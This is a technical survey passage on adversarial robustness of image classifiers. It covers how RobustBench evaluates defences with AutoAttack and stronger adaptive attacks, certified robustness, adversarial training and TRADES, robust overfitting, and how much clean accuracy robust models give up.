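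The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only models on which AutoAttack is likely to work. This excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop while classifying. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves. It is a sequence of attacks, each of which tries only the pictures on which the earlier ones failed. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular model. If an adaptive attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate "best known" column.

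That column has changed the conclusions about some methods. MeanSparse, for example, adds an operation to an already trained robust model. This appeared to improve robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack using BPDA reduced accuracy to slightly below the original model's AutoAttack result. RobustBench lists MeanSparse for two CIFAR-10 models. For the stronger one, the operation raised accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the BPDA attack lowered it to 73.10%. For the other, accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08% and then fell to 68.94%. On the CIFAR-100 list, it rose from 42.67% to 44.78% and then fell to 42.25%.

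Randomised models can produce much larger errors. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that looks at noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it with AutoAttack, including the version for randomised models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the model with the published code and attacked it again. They found that the rule for combining the layers masked the gradients, so they replaced it with a simple average, attacked this easier model, and tried the resulting pictures on the original.

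| Attack on the CIFAR-10 version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on the simplified model | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to about 14% under this attack. These tests used only 100 pictures, but the drops are far too large to be sampling error. An attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. An earlier version of this one did so because a bug let the changes exceed the budget. The researchers now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program.

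Stronger attacks have lowered AutoAttack's accuracy estimates much less for ordinary adversarially trained networks. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built attack combinations with a program that repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most additional pictures per step. These combinations gave the lowest estimates yet for 29 of 45 leading defences. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that combining 17 attacks lowered the accuracy of top CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.99 points compared with AutoAttack.

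Shortcuts in evaluation cause errors of a similar size. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used fewer steps, which gave accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. Differences this small between papers may therefore reflect the attacks, not the models. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) suggests screening new defences with a low-compute attack. If a new model looks weaker than an older one under this attack, more computation cannot improve its result, because extra searching can only lower the estimate of its robustness. If the new model looks stronger, the screening is inconclusive.

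Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give direct evidence that attacks miss harmful changes. They attacked an ImageNet model with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm), and the attack succeeded on 63.50% of the pictures the model had classified correctly. They then added a second limit, of 4/255 on the change to each value. Every change that meets both limits also meets the first, so adding the second cannot raise the true success rate. The measured rate rose to 67.25%, so the first attack must have missed harmful changes on at least 3.75% of those pictures.

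### Proofs of robustness

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can alter a particular prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which the certification method finds such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a model may be robust on a picture even when the method cannot prove it.

One approach limits how fast the scores can change. A network g is 1-Lipschitz if ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs, which designers can guarantee by giving each layer this property. Changing the input by a distance of at most ε then moves the score vector by at most ε, and the gap between any two scores by at most √2·ε. If the correct class leads every other class by more than √2·ε, no change of that size can alter the prediction. For the common limit of ε = 36/255, or about 0.141, the lead must exceed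 about 0.20. Checking this takes a single run of the network.

Randomised smoothing can produce a certificate for almost any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. No change shorter than this radius can alter the answer:

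radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.160, which is enough for a budget of 0.141. With 0.8 and 0.2, the radius is 0.105, which is too small. The exact probabilities are unknown and must be estimated from thousands of samples, so a real certificate holds only with high probability. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but hides details that the classifier needs.

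Both methods can greatly reduce clean accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) built a single network design that could reach either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the training loss, but not both at once. The certified result is for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, which is so small that spreading it evenly over the image changes each color value by less than one of the 255 steps.

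Training for provable robustness at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy even more. RobustBench lists a network from 2020, trained so that its robustness would be easy to prove, with a certified accuracy of 32.24%. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, compared with 94.78% for the standard model on the same list.

### Bracketing the true value

Together, a proof and an attack put limits on both sides of the true value:

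certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The 2020 network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its robust accuracy must be between the proved 32.24% and 32.64%. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 3,224 are provably safe, 6,736 are misclassified either initially or under attack, and 40 are undecided. Croce and Hein report a similarly narrow range, 93.32% proved and 93.96% under attack, for a network trained on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. That network's clean accuracy is 98.38%, so provable robustness reduces clean accuracy far less on this easier task.

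The range is this narrow only because the designers trained both networks so that their robustness could be proved. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often greatly underestimate the robustness of other models, so RobustBench ranks models using attacks alone. Its most robust models have upper bounds above 70% but no lower bounds close to that. Confidence in their scores depends on how many different attacks have failed to lower them.

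### How a weak attack can hide a trade-off

A weak attack misses some of a model's boundary error but doesn't affect its measured clean accuracy. A model that has stayed fragile can therefore seem to have gained robustness without losing clean accuracy, when it kept that accuracy by staying fragile. Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 include several examples.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
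|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |

According to the original papers, the four newer methods beat ordinary adversarial training on both measures. Under AutoAttack, all four are less robust than ordinary adversarial training, and robust accuracy falls with each row down the table as clean accuracy rises. Among all 25 models without randomness that Croce and Hein tested at this budget, the seven with the highest clean accuracy were less robust than Madry and colleagues' model.

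This does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, since some later models trained on far more data do better on both measures. But showing that a model avoids it requires an attack strong enough to find the boundary error that weaker attacks miss, and even AutoAttack may not be strong enough. RobustBench includes a model made by adding a neural ODE block to an existing robust network. The original network has 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy. With the block, clean accuracy is 93.73% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.28%. When researchers also tested perturbations computed against the original network, robust accuracy fell to 64.20%, so the block raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered measured robust accuracy by 2.36 points.

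## Training on worst-case loss and what it does to clean accuracy

Researchers can use the search that measures adversarial loss to lower it as well. In adversarial training, a program attacks the model at every step and then adjusts the model to do better on the attacked pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula:

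min_θ E[ max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss on one picture. The outer minimum means choosing the parameters that make the average of this loss as low as possible.

The formula does not include clean loss, so two models with the same adversarial loss score equally under it, even if one has lower clean loss. Clean loss can never exceed adversarial loss, so a model with almost no adversarial loss would also have almost no clean loss. On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, however, models' adversarial loss remains far above zero.

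### One training step

A typical step on CIFAR-10, with the batch size and attack settings that Zhang and colleagues use, goes like this:

1. Take 128 training pictures.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each picture, with a step size of 0.007 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.
3. Hold the perturbed pictures fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.
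4. Discard the perturbed pictures. When the same originals come up again, attack them afresh, because the model has changed.

Each PGD step costs about as much as a parameter update, so ten of them make training about eleven times as expensive.

The third step treats the perturbed pictures as ordinary data, although they depend on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If the parameters change slightly, the worst perturbation may move a little, but near a maximum this barely changes the loss. The gradient at the worst perturbation is therefore the gradient of the worst-case loss.

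PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find perturbations with much higher loss. APGD-CE, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, later lowered the measured accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model by only 2.3 points, so the conjecture was roughly right for that model.

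A linear classifier with two input features shows how adversarial training can discard useful information. Suppose both weights are 1, ε is 0.3, and an input labeled +1 is (1, 0.2). Both features point to the right class. An ordinary training step with a learning rate of 1 raises the weights to 1.23 and 1.05. But the worst allowed change makes the input (0.7, −0.1), so the second feature points to the wrong class. An adversarial step raises the first weight to 1.25 and lowers the second to 0.96. If every input looks like this one or its mirror image, training pushes the second weight down to about zero, and the model makes almost no use of a feature that was right every time on clean data.

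Losing the weak features does no harm in the example, because the first feature is enough. On real pictures, weak features may correct the mistakes of strong ones, so losing them can lower clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 95.29% with ordinary training and 85.49% with adversarial training. For a smaller network on handwritten digits, the figures were 99.50% and 99.36%.

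### TRADES and the price of robustness

TRADES gives clean loss a term of its own. For each picture it minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the clean loss. The second compares the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed pictures, and is large if a small change to the picture can alter the output a lot. Later papers often write the weight 1/λ as λ, so their "λ = 6" means 1/λ = 6 here.

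The two terms are substitutes for clean error and boundary error, which add up to robust error. Gradients can't reduce these errors directly because they are counts, which don't change smoothly with the parameters. With two classes, the model gives a single score whose sign is the prediction, so f(x) · f(x + δ) is negative exactly when the perturbation δ flips the prediction. Zhang and colleagues penalised low values of this product. They proved that a clean-loss term and this penalty together give an upper bound on how far robust error exceeds the lowest achievable clean error, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every dataset and classifier. The ten-class version is a heuristic extension.

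The correct label y appears only in the first term. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a clean picture, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after the worst change. Implementations usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.097 here whether the picture belongs to the first class or the second. The clean loss is 0.36 if it belongs to the first class and 1.61 if it belongs to the second. The second term therefore also works on unlabelled pictures, and robust self-training uses it that way. Its disadvantage is that it also rewards consistent predictions on pictures the model gets wrong.

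TRADES also changes the attack by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the clean picture before the first step. The second term is at its minimum when the perturbed picture equals the clean one, so its gradient there is zero and, without the noise, PGD could not move from the clean picture.

In the example of alternating stripes, a weight close to zero produces the classifier that follows every stripe, and a very large weight produces the one that always answers "positive". On real data, changing the weight moves a model between less extreme points. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights. The last column of the table below shows how many points of robust accuracy the model gained for each point of clean accuracy it lost, compared with the row above.

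| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

As the weight increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. The last gain in robust accuracy, 0.39 points, is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, but the accompanying 1.18-point loss of clean accuracy is well outside that range.

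On MNIST, the same increase from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, while robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. The perturbation budget was 0.1, more than three times the CIFAR-10 budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy fell so little because recognising digits is an easier task. The amount of clean accuracy lost to robust training therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method.

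These results are from 2019 and used a weaker attack than today's standard. For a larger TRADES model with a weight of 6, AutoAttack later found 3.5 points more error than 20 steps of PGD. The true robust accuracies here are probably also lower than the table shows. If PGD missed more errors at some weights than at others, the exchange rates would also change.

### Robust overfitting

The length of training can matter more than the choice of objective. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually improves or holds steady as a network fits its training data more closely. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point, adversarial loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on the test images. They called this robust overfitting in their paper, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

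On CIFAR-10, the training schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) at epoch 100, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Robust test error fell briefly to 43.2% but soon began to rise, reaching 51.4% by the end of training. The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end | Increase (points) |
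|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255, ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 128/255, ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255, ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | 76/255, ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that scored best during training. On CIFAR-10 it recovers the 8.2 points in the table. Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights, and data augmentation, which alters training pictures to add variety. None of these alone did much better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled data sometimes did, but the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

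The extra training barely lowers clean accuracy and can even raise it. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.19% clean and 51.80% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in its main results. A model from the final epoch had 86.82% and 46.07%. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) describes a CIFAR-100 experiment in which the final model had slightly higher clean accuracy than the most robust one (58.58% against 58.22%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (24.23% against 24.88%). Someone who watched only clean test error would see no reason to stop. Early stopping can slightly lower clean accuracy, but it usually prevents a much larger loss of robust accuracy.

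Robust overfitting also distorts comparisons between methods. In Zhang and colleagues' original tests, TRADES beat Mądry and colleagues' model by 9.6 points of robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on stopping training early. When they ran TRADES themselves, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best point to 50.6% at the end. Ordinary adversarial training, also stopped at its best point, had a robust error of 43.2%, slightly below the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from stopping early. Rice and colleagues picked the best point using the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but a separate validation set avoids this.

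The remaining difference also seems to come from trading clean accuracy for robustness. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two methods on a ResNet-18, using the best checkpoint for each. TRADES with a weight of 6 was 0.9 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack, but 3.3 points less accurate on clean data.

### Three newer objectives

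Several recent methods try to improve the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy by changing how the model learns from difficult images. Three of them start from different explanations of what goes wrong.

**Robust Perception.** Wang and Liu compared a model's scores on clean and perturbed test pictures. In an ordinary model, the scores changed more when the attack succeeded than when it failed, but in an adversarially trained model, they changed less when it succeeded. Wang and Liu concluded that adversarial training already makes the model too insensitive on the pictures it fails to defend, and that it fails because the decision boundary is too close to them. Their method adds a loss term that makes scores change at a steady rate along the path from the clean picture to the perturbed one. For example, if a score falls from 5 to 3, it should be 4 halfway.

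The measurement may have a simpler explanation. Pictures near a boundary tend to get less extreme scores, which have less room to change. The comparison used the squared difference between raw scores, so it can't easily separate this effect from excessive learning.

**Robust Alignment.** Wang and colleagues studied "boundary samples", training pictures that the model classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the budget can flip. During training, they cut the perturbation of these pictures to a tenth or to nothing. The model's robustness hardly changed, and the small perturbation gave better clean accuracy than the full one. Reducing the perturbation of the other pictures greatly weakened the model. They concluded that full-strength attacks on boundary samples complicate the decision boundary without making the model more robust. Their method therefore perturbs these pictures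 at a tenth of the budget. It also makes two differently cropped or flipped copies of a picture, perturbs and blends them, and trains the model so that its prediction on the blend matches the average of its predictions on the two clean copies.

**Difficulty-proportional label smoothing.** Lee and colleagues attribute the fall in robust test accuracy during training to memorisation. They ranked training pictures by how often the model misclassified them during training. Under attack, a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 could correctly classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest pictures, but a model trained without those pictures got 0% of them right, so the first model had apparently learned nothing general from them. After the learning rate cut, robust accuracy on the hardest training pictures began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall.

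Training on only the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 easiest pictures produced a starker result:

| Training pictures | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard pictures are almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training but nearly useless for adversarial training. A model adversarially trained on them did worse under attack than random guessing. Removing the 10,000 hardest pictures from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%.

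Lee and colleagues' method keeps the hard pictures but softens their labels. The easiest picture's label puts all the probability on the correct class. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, the hardest picture's label puts only half on that class and divides the rest among the other nine. This weakens the pressure on the model to memorise the hard pictures.

The table compares each method with the adversarial training baseline from the same experiments. Lee and colleagues used adaptive auto attack (A³), a different attack from AutoAttack, so their figures can be compared only with each other.

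| Network and attack | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| | TRADES, weight 6 | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| | Robust Perception | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| | Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack | Adversarial training | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| | Robust Alignment | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| WideResNet-28-10, A³ | Adversarial training | 87.19% | 51.80% |
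| | Label smoothing by difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% |

All three methods gain between 0.8 and 2.2 points of robust accuracy with little or no loss of clean accuracy. This is a better trade-off than TRADES achieves, so earlier objectives lost some clean accuracy unnecessarily. But the gains are small compared with the 8.2 points that depend on early stopping, and they don't appear in every case. Adding the Robust Perception term to TRADES raised clean accuracy by 0.35 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.15. Adding it to MART, which emphasizes misclassified images, raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.33 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5.

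The strength of label smoothing also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With the mildest setting Lee and colleagues tried, where the hardest image's label keeps 90% on the correct class, both measures improved, to 87.73% clean and 52.37% robust. Stronger smoothing raised robust accuracy further but lowered clean accuracy, reaching 54.29% robust with 86.09% clean. The strongest setting lowered both.

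Some of the benefit of Robust Alignment may come from consistency training, an older method that makes predictions agree on two perturbed versions of the same image. Consistency training reached 83.42% clean accuracy and 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack on the same ResNet-18. Robust Alignment scores 0.27 and 0.22 points higher, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

Results for the same method also differ between papers. On a close relative of ResNet-18, Wang and Liu report 82.63% clean accuracy and 51.00% AutoAttack accuracy for their method, Robust Perception, combined with an existing one, ReBAT. The *Robust Alignment* paper lists Robust Perception at 82.27% and 50.75% on the same type of network, and its own method at 82.76% and 51.65%. With Wang and Liu's figures, Robust Alignment's lead would shrink from 0.49 to 0.13 points in clean accuracy and from 0.90 to 0.65 points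 under attack.

### Where the explanations conflict

An older view is that models learn too little from difficult pictures. GAIRAT, for example, gives extra weight to pictures near the decision boundary. In the CIFAR-100 results that Wang and colleagues collected for ResNet-18, it has 58.43% clean accuracy but only 17.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for ordinary adversarial training. All three newer methods instead ease the demands on the model, either for difficult pictures or for its response to perturbations in general.

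The two groups disagree about why this helps, but they studied different pictures. Wang and colleagues found that the treatment of boundary samples, which the model currently gets right, hardly affects robustness. In that experiment, they trained on misclassified pictures without any perturbation. Lee and colleagues found that removing hard pictures, which the model got wrong most often, improves robustness. Attacking a picture that the model barely gets right could add little robustness, while forcing the model to fit one that it keeps getting wrong reduces it.

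The conflict between Wang and Liu's account and Lee and colleagues' is harder to resolve. Both describe a kind of excessive learning, but Wang and Liu's concerns test pictures whose scores move too little, while Lee and colleagues' concerns training pictures that the model memorises. If memorisation is the main problem, softer labels on the hardest pictures should remove most of it, and smoothing the path between clean and perturbed scores should add little. If the problem is the position of the boundary, the benefits of the two remedies should add up. Training the same network with each remedy alone and with both, under the same attack, would help to distinguish these explanations.

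## How much clean accuracy robust models give up

Papers on robust models usually report a model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and compare both with earlier robust models. They rarely report the clean accuracy of a comparable standard model, so readers can't tell how much robust training lowered it. VanillaBench, which Bunzel published in July 2026, makes this comparison for 186 models from four RobustBench leaderboards. It defines the clean-accuracy gap as the robust model's clean accuracy minus the standard model's. A gap of −5 means that the robust model misclassifies five more clean images in every hundred than the standard model does.

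### Why the choice of standard model matters

One CIFAR-10 model from 2023, a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers deep and ten times the usual width), has a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 2 to 7 points lower than a standard model's, depending on which standard model is used for comparison.

| Standard model | Its accuracy | Gap (points) |
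|---|---|---|
| Best on the Papers with Code leaderboard | 99.50% | −7.06 |
| Median on the same leaderboard | 98.90% | −6.46 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as its designers reported it | 96.0% | −3.56 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as RobustBench lists it | 94.78% | −2.34 |

The first row is useful for someone deciding whether to deploy a robust model or the best standard one. It overstates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the leading standard models also have different architectures and were trained on huge collections of other images before CIFAR-10.

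The last two rows compare networks of the same design, but the robust model also trained on 20 million synthetic images that the standard models did not have. When Zhang and colleagues trained one network with standard and robust training on the same data, clean accuracy was 9.8 points lower with robust training. The extra data therefore made up for part of the lost accuracy, leaving a gap of −3.56.

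VanillaBench reports the following mean gaps, in percentage points. For its architecture comparison, Bunzel looked up the standard accuracy of each robust model's network, or of a similar network if there was no published figure. The last column excludes comparisons that use a similar network.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best | Against the median | Same or similar architecture | Exact architecture |
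|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |

Robust models trail the best standard model by 7.7 to 29.5 points of clean accuracy on average, but trail standard models of the same architecture by only 4.0 to 14.0. On ImageNet, using the median standard model as the reference instead of the best one nearly halves the gap, because the standard models on that leaderboard range from 38.1% to 91.0%. Comparing each robust model with the best standard model of its own year makes almost no difference, because the best standard CIFAR results date from 2020 or earlier and most of the robust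 models are therefore compared with the same standard model as before.

The averages also mix very different models. The largest CIFAR-10 gap, −54.77, belongs to the small provably robust network from 2020. The smallest gap against an exact architecture at the ℓ∞ budget, −2.18, appears to belong to a ResNet-18 that is barely robust, with 90.84% clean accuracy but only 1.35% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists four CIFAR-10 entries with less than 2% robust accuracy, and VanillaBench counts them like any other. Leaving them out would lower the mean clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so they affect the extremes more than the average.

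### Problems with the references

Bunzel took the reference accuracies from papers and public code, where training methods differ, rather than training standard models. The two published figures for the WideResNet-28-10 are 1.2 points apart, about a third of the −3.56-point gap above.

Substitute architectures cause larger errors. VanillaBench uses them for 94 of the 184 models that have an architecture match. For the WideResNet-70-16, a popular choice for robust training, it substitutes the WideResNet-40-8, whose standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.34%. This baseline is probably too low, because the WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% with about one-seventh as many parameters as the WideResNet-70-16. Three robust models at the ℓ2 budget exceed the substitute's clean accuracy by 0.17 to 0.40 points, but none at that budget matches a standard model of exactly its own architecture, and the closest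 is 0.84 points behind.

On CIFAR-100, the same substitution seems to overstate the gap instead. VanillaBench lists one robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points behind its standard counterpart, which implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%. The largest gap in the CIFAR-100 comparison, −34.48 for a model with 60.86% clean accuracy, implies the same figure. But 95.34% is the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the first gap −5.62. The exact-architecture average of −13.96 avoids this error but covers only ten models.

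VanillaBench counts all 30 ImageNet models as exact matches, but several have a modified first stage and one combines two different networks. Bunzel matched modified networks to the closest standard design.

VanillaBench also has references meant to exclude standard models trained on extra data. On every dataset, the best model "without extra data" has the same accuracy as the best model overall. On ImageNet that model is CoCa, which was trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. The filter relies on a label in the Papers with Code database, which is evidently wrong for some of the strongest models. These rows therefore can't be used to compare robust models with standard ones trained on the same data.

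Some captions under the paper's charts contradict its tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for CIFAR-100, where the average in the tables is 66.61%. A third compares ImageNet models against a standard accuracy of 93.58%, which is higher than that of the best standard model in the tables. RobustBench's lists match the tables.

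VanillaBench also lists a MeanSparse model as the most robust in all four settings, because it uses only AutoAttack results. In the model lists that Croce and colleagues publish, the ImageNet and ℓ2 versions of MeanSparse are less robust under stronger attacks than the models they were meant to improve, as are the CIFAR versions for the ℓ∞ budget. This hardly affects the clean-accuracy gap, because MeanSparse changes clean accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

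### How the budget and the task change the gap

The averages for the four settings come from different collections of models, so they don't isolate the effect of the budget or the dataset. Some research groups have trained the same network for several settings, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows results for the WideResNet-28-10 from two combinations of method and year, with the gap to the standard network in brackets.

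| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0% | 96.0% | 80.75% |
| Robust, 2021 | 87.33% (−8.67) | 91.79% (−4.21) | 62.41% (−18.34) |
| Robust, 2023 | 92.44% (−3.56) | 95.16% (−0.84) | 72.58% (−8.17) |

For both methods, the gap at the ℓ2 budget is less than half the gap at the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ2 budget is a weaker requirement for most pictures. The 2023 ℓ2 model also trained on 50 million synthetic pictures instead of the ℓ∞ model's 20 million, so the budget may not account for the whole difference.

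The gap in clean accuracy is more than twice as many percentage points on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but it is smaller relative to the standard network's errors. The 2023 method raises clean error from 4.0% to 7.6% on CIFAR-10, an increase of 89%, and from 19.3% to 27.4% on CIFAR-100, an increase of 42%. A harder task has more pictures near a decision boundary that a robust network can get wrong, but the standard network already makes many more mistakes on it.

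ImageNet models are evaluated at half the ℓ∞ budget used for CIFAR-10, but robust models can still lose substantial clean accuracy. On RobustBench, a standard ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy, while a robust one from 2020 has 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy. This 12.50-point drop in clean accuracy is larger than the average drop for CIFAR-10, so the budget alone can't explain the difference between the two datasets.

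### Both accuracies have risen over the years

The gap has also shrunk over time. The next table tracks the record robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, using each model's lowest accuracy under any attack. No entry from 2022 beat the 2021 record.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
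| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

On ImageNet, each model that set a new record for robust accuracy between 2019 and early 2023 was also more accurate on clean images than the previous record-holder. The record rose from 29.22% to 59.56%, and the leading model's clean accuracy rose from 62.56% to 78.92%. The current leader is 0.12 points more robust than the early 2023 model but 0.30 points less accurate on clean images.

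The average model has improved less steadily. VanillaBench shows that the mean clean accuracy of new CIFAR-10 models fell from 86.99% in 2019 to 84.56% in 2020, and from 93.16% in 2023 to 91.42% in 2024. But the most robust models tend to be more accurate. The ten most robust at this budget average 93.65% clean accuracy, six points above the average for all 98.

When the leaderboard was new, Croce and colleagues observed that extra training data reduced the trade-off, but that every highly robust ℓ∞ model was still noticeably less accurate on clean data than standard models. This is still true of the top entry, the 2024 record-holder, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 5.8 points below the best standard model's.

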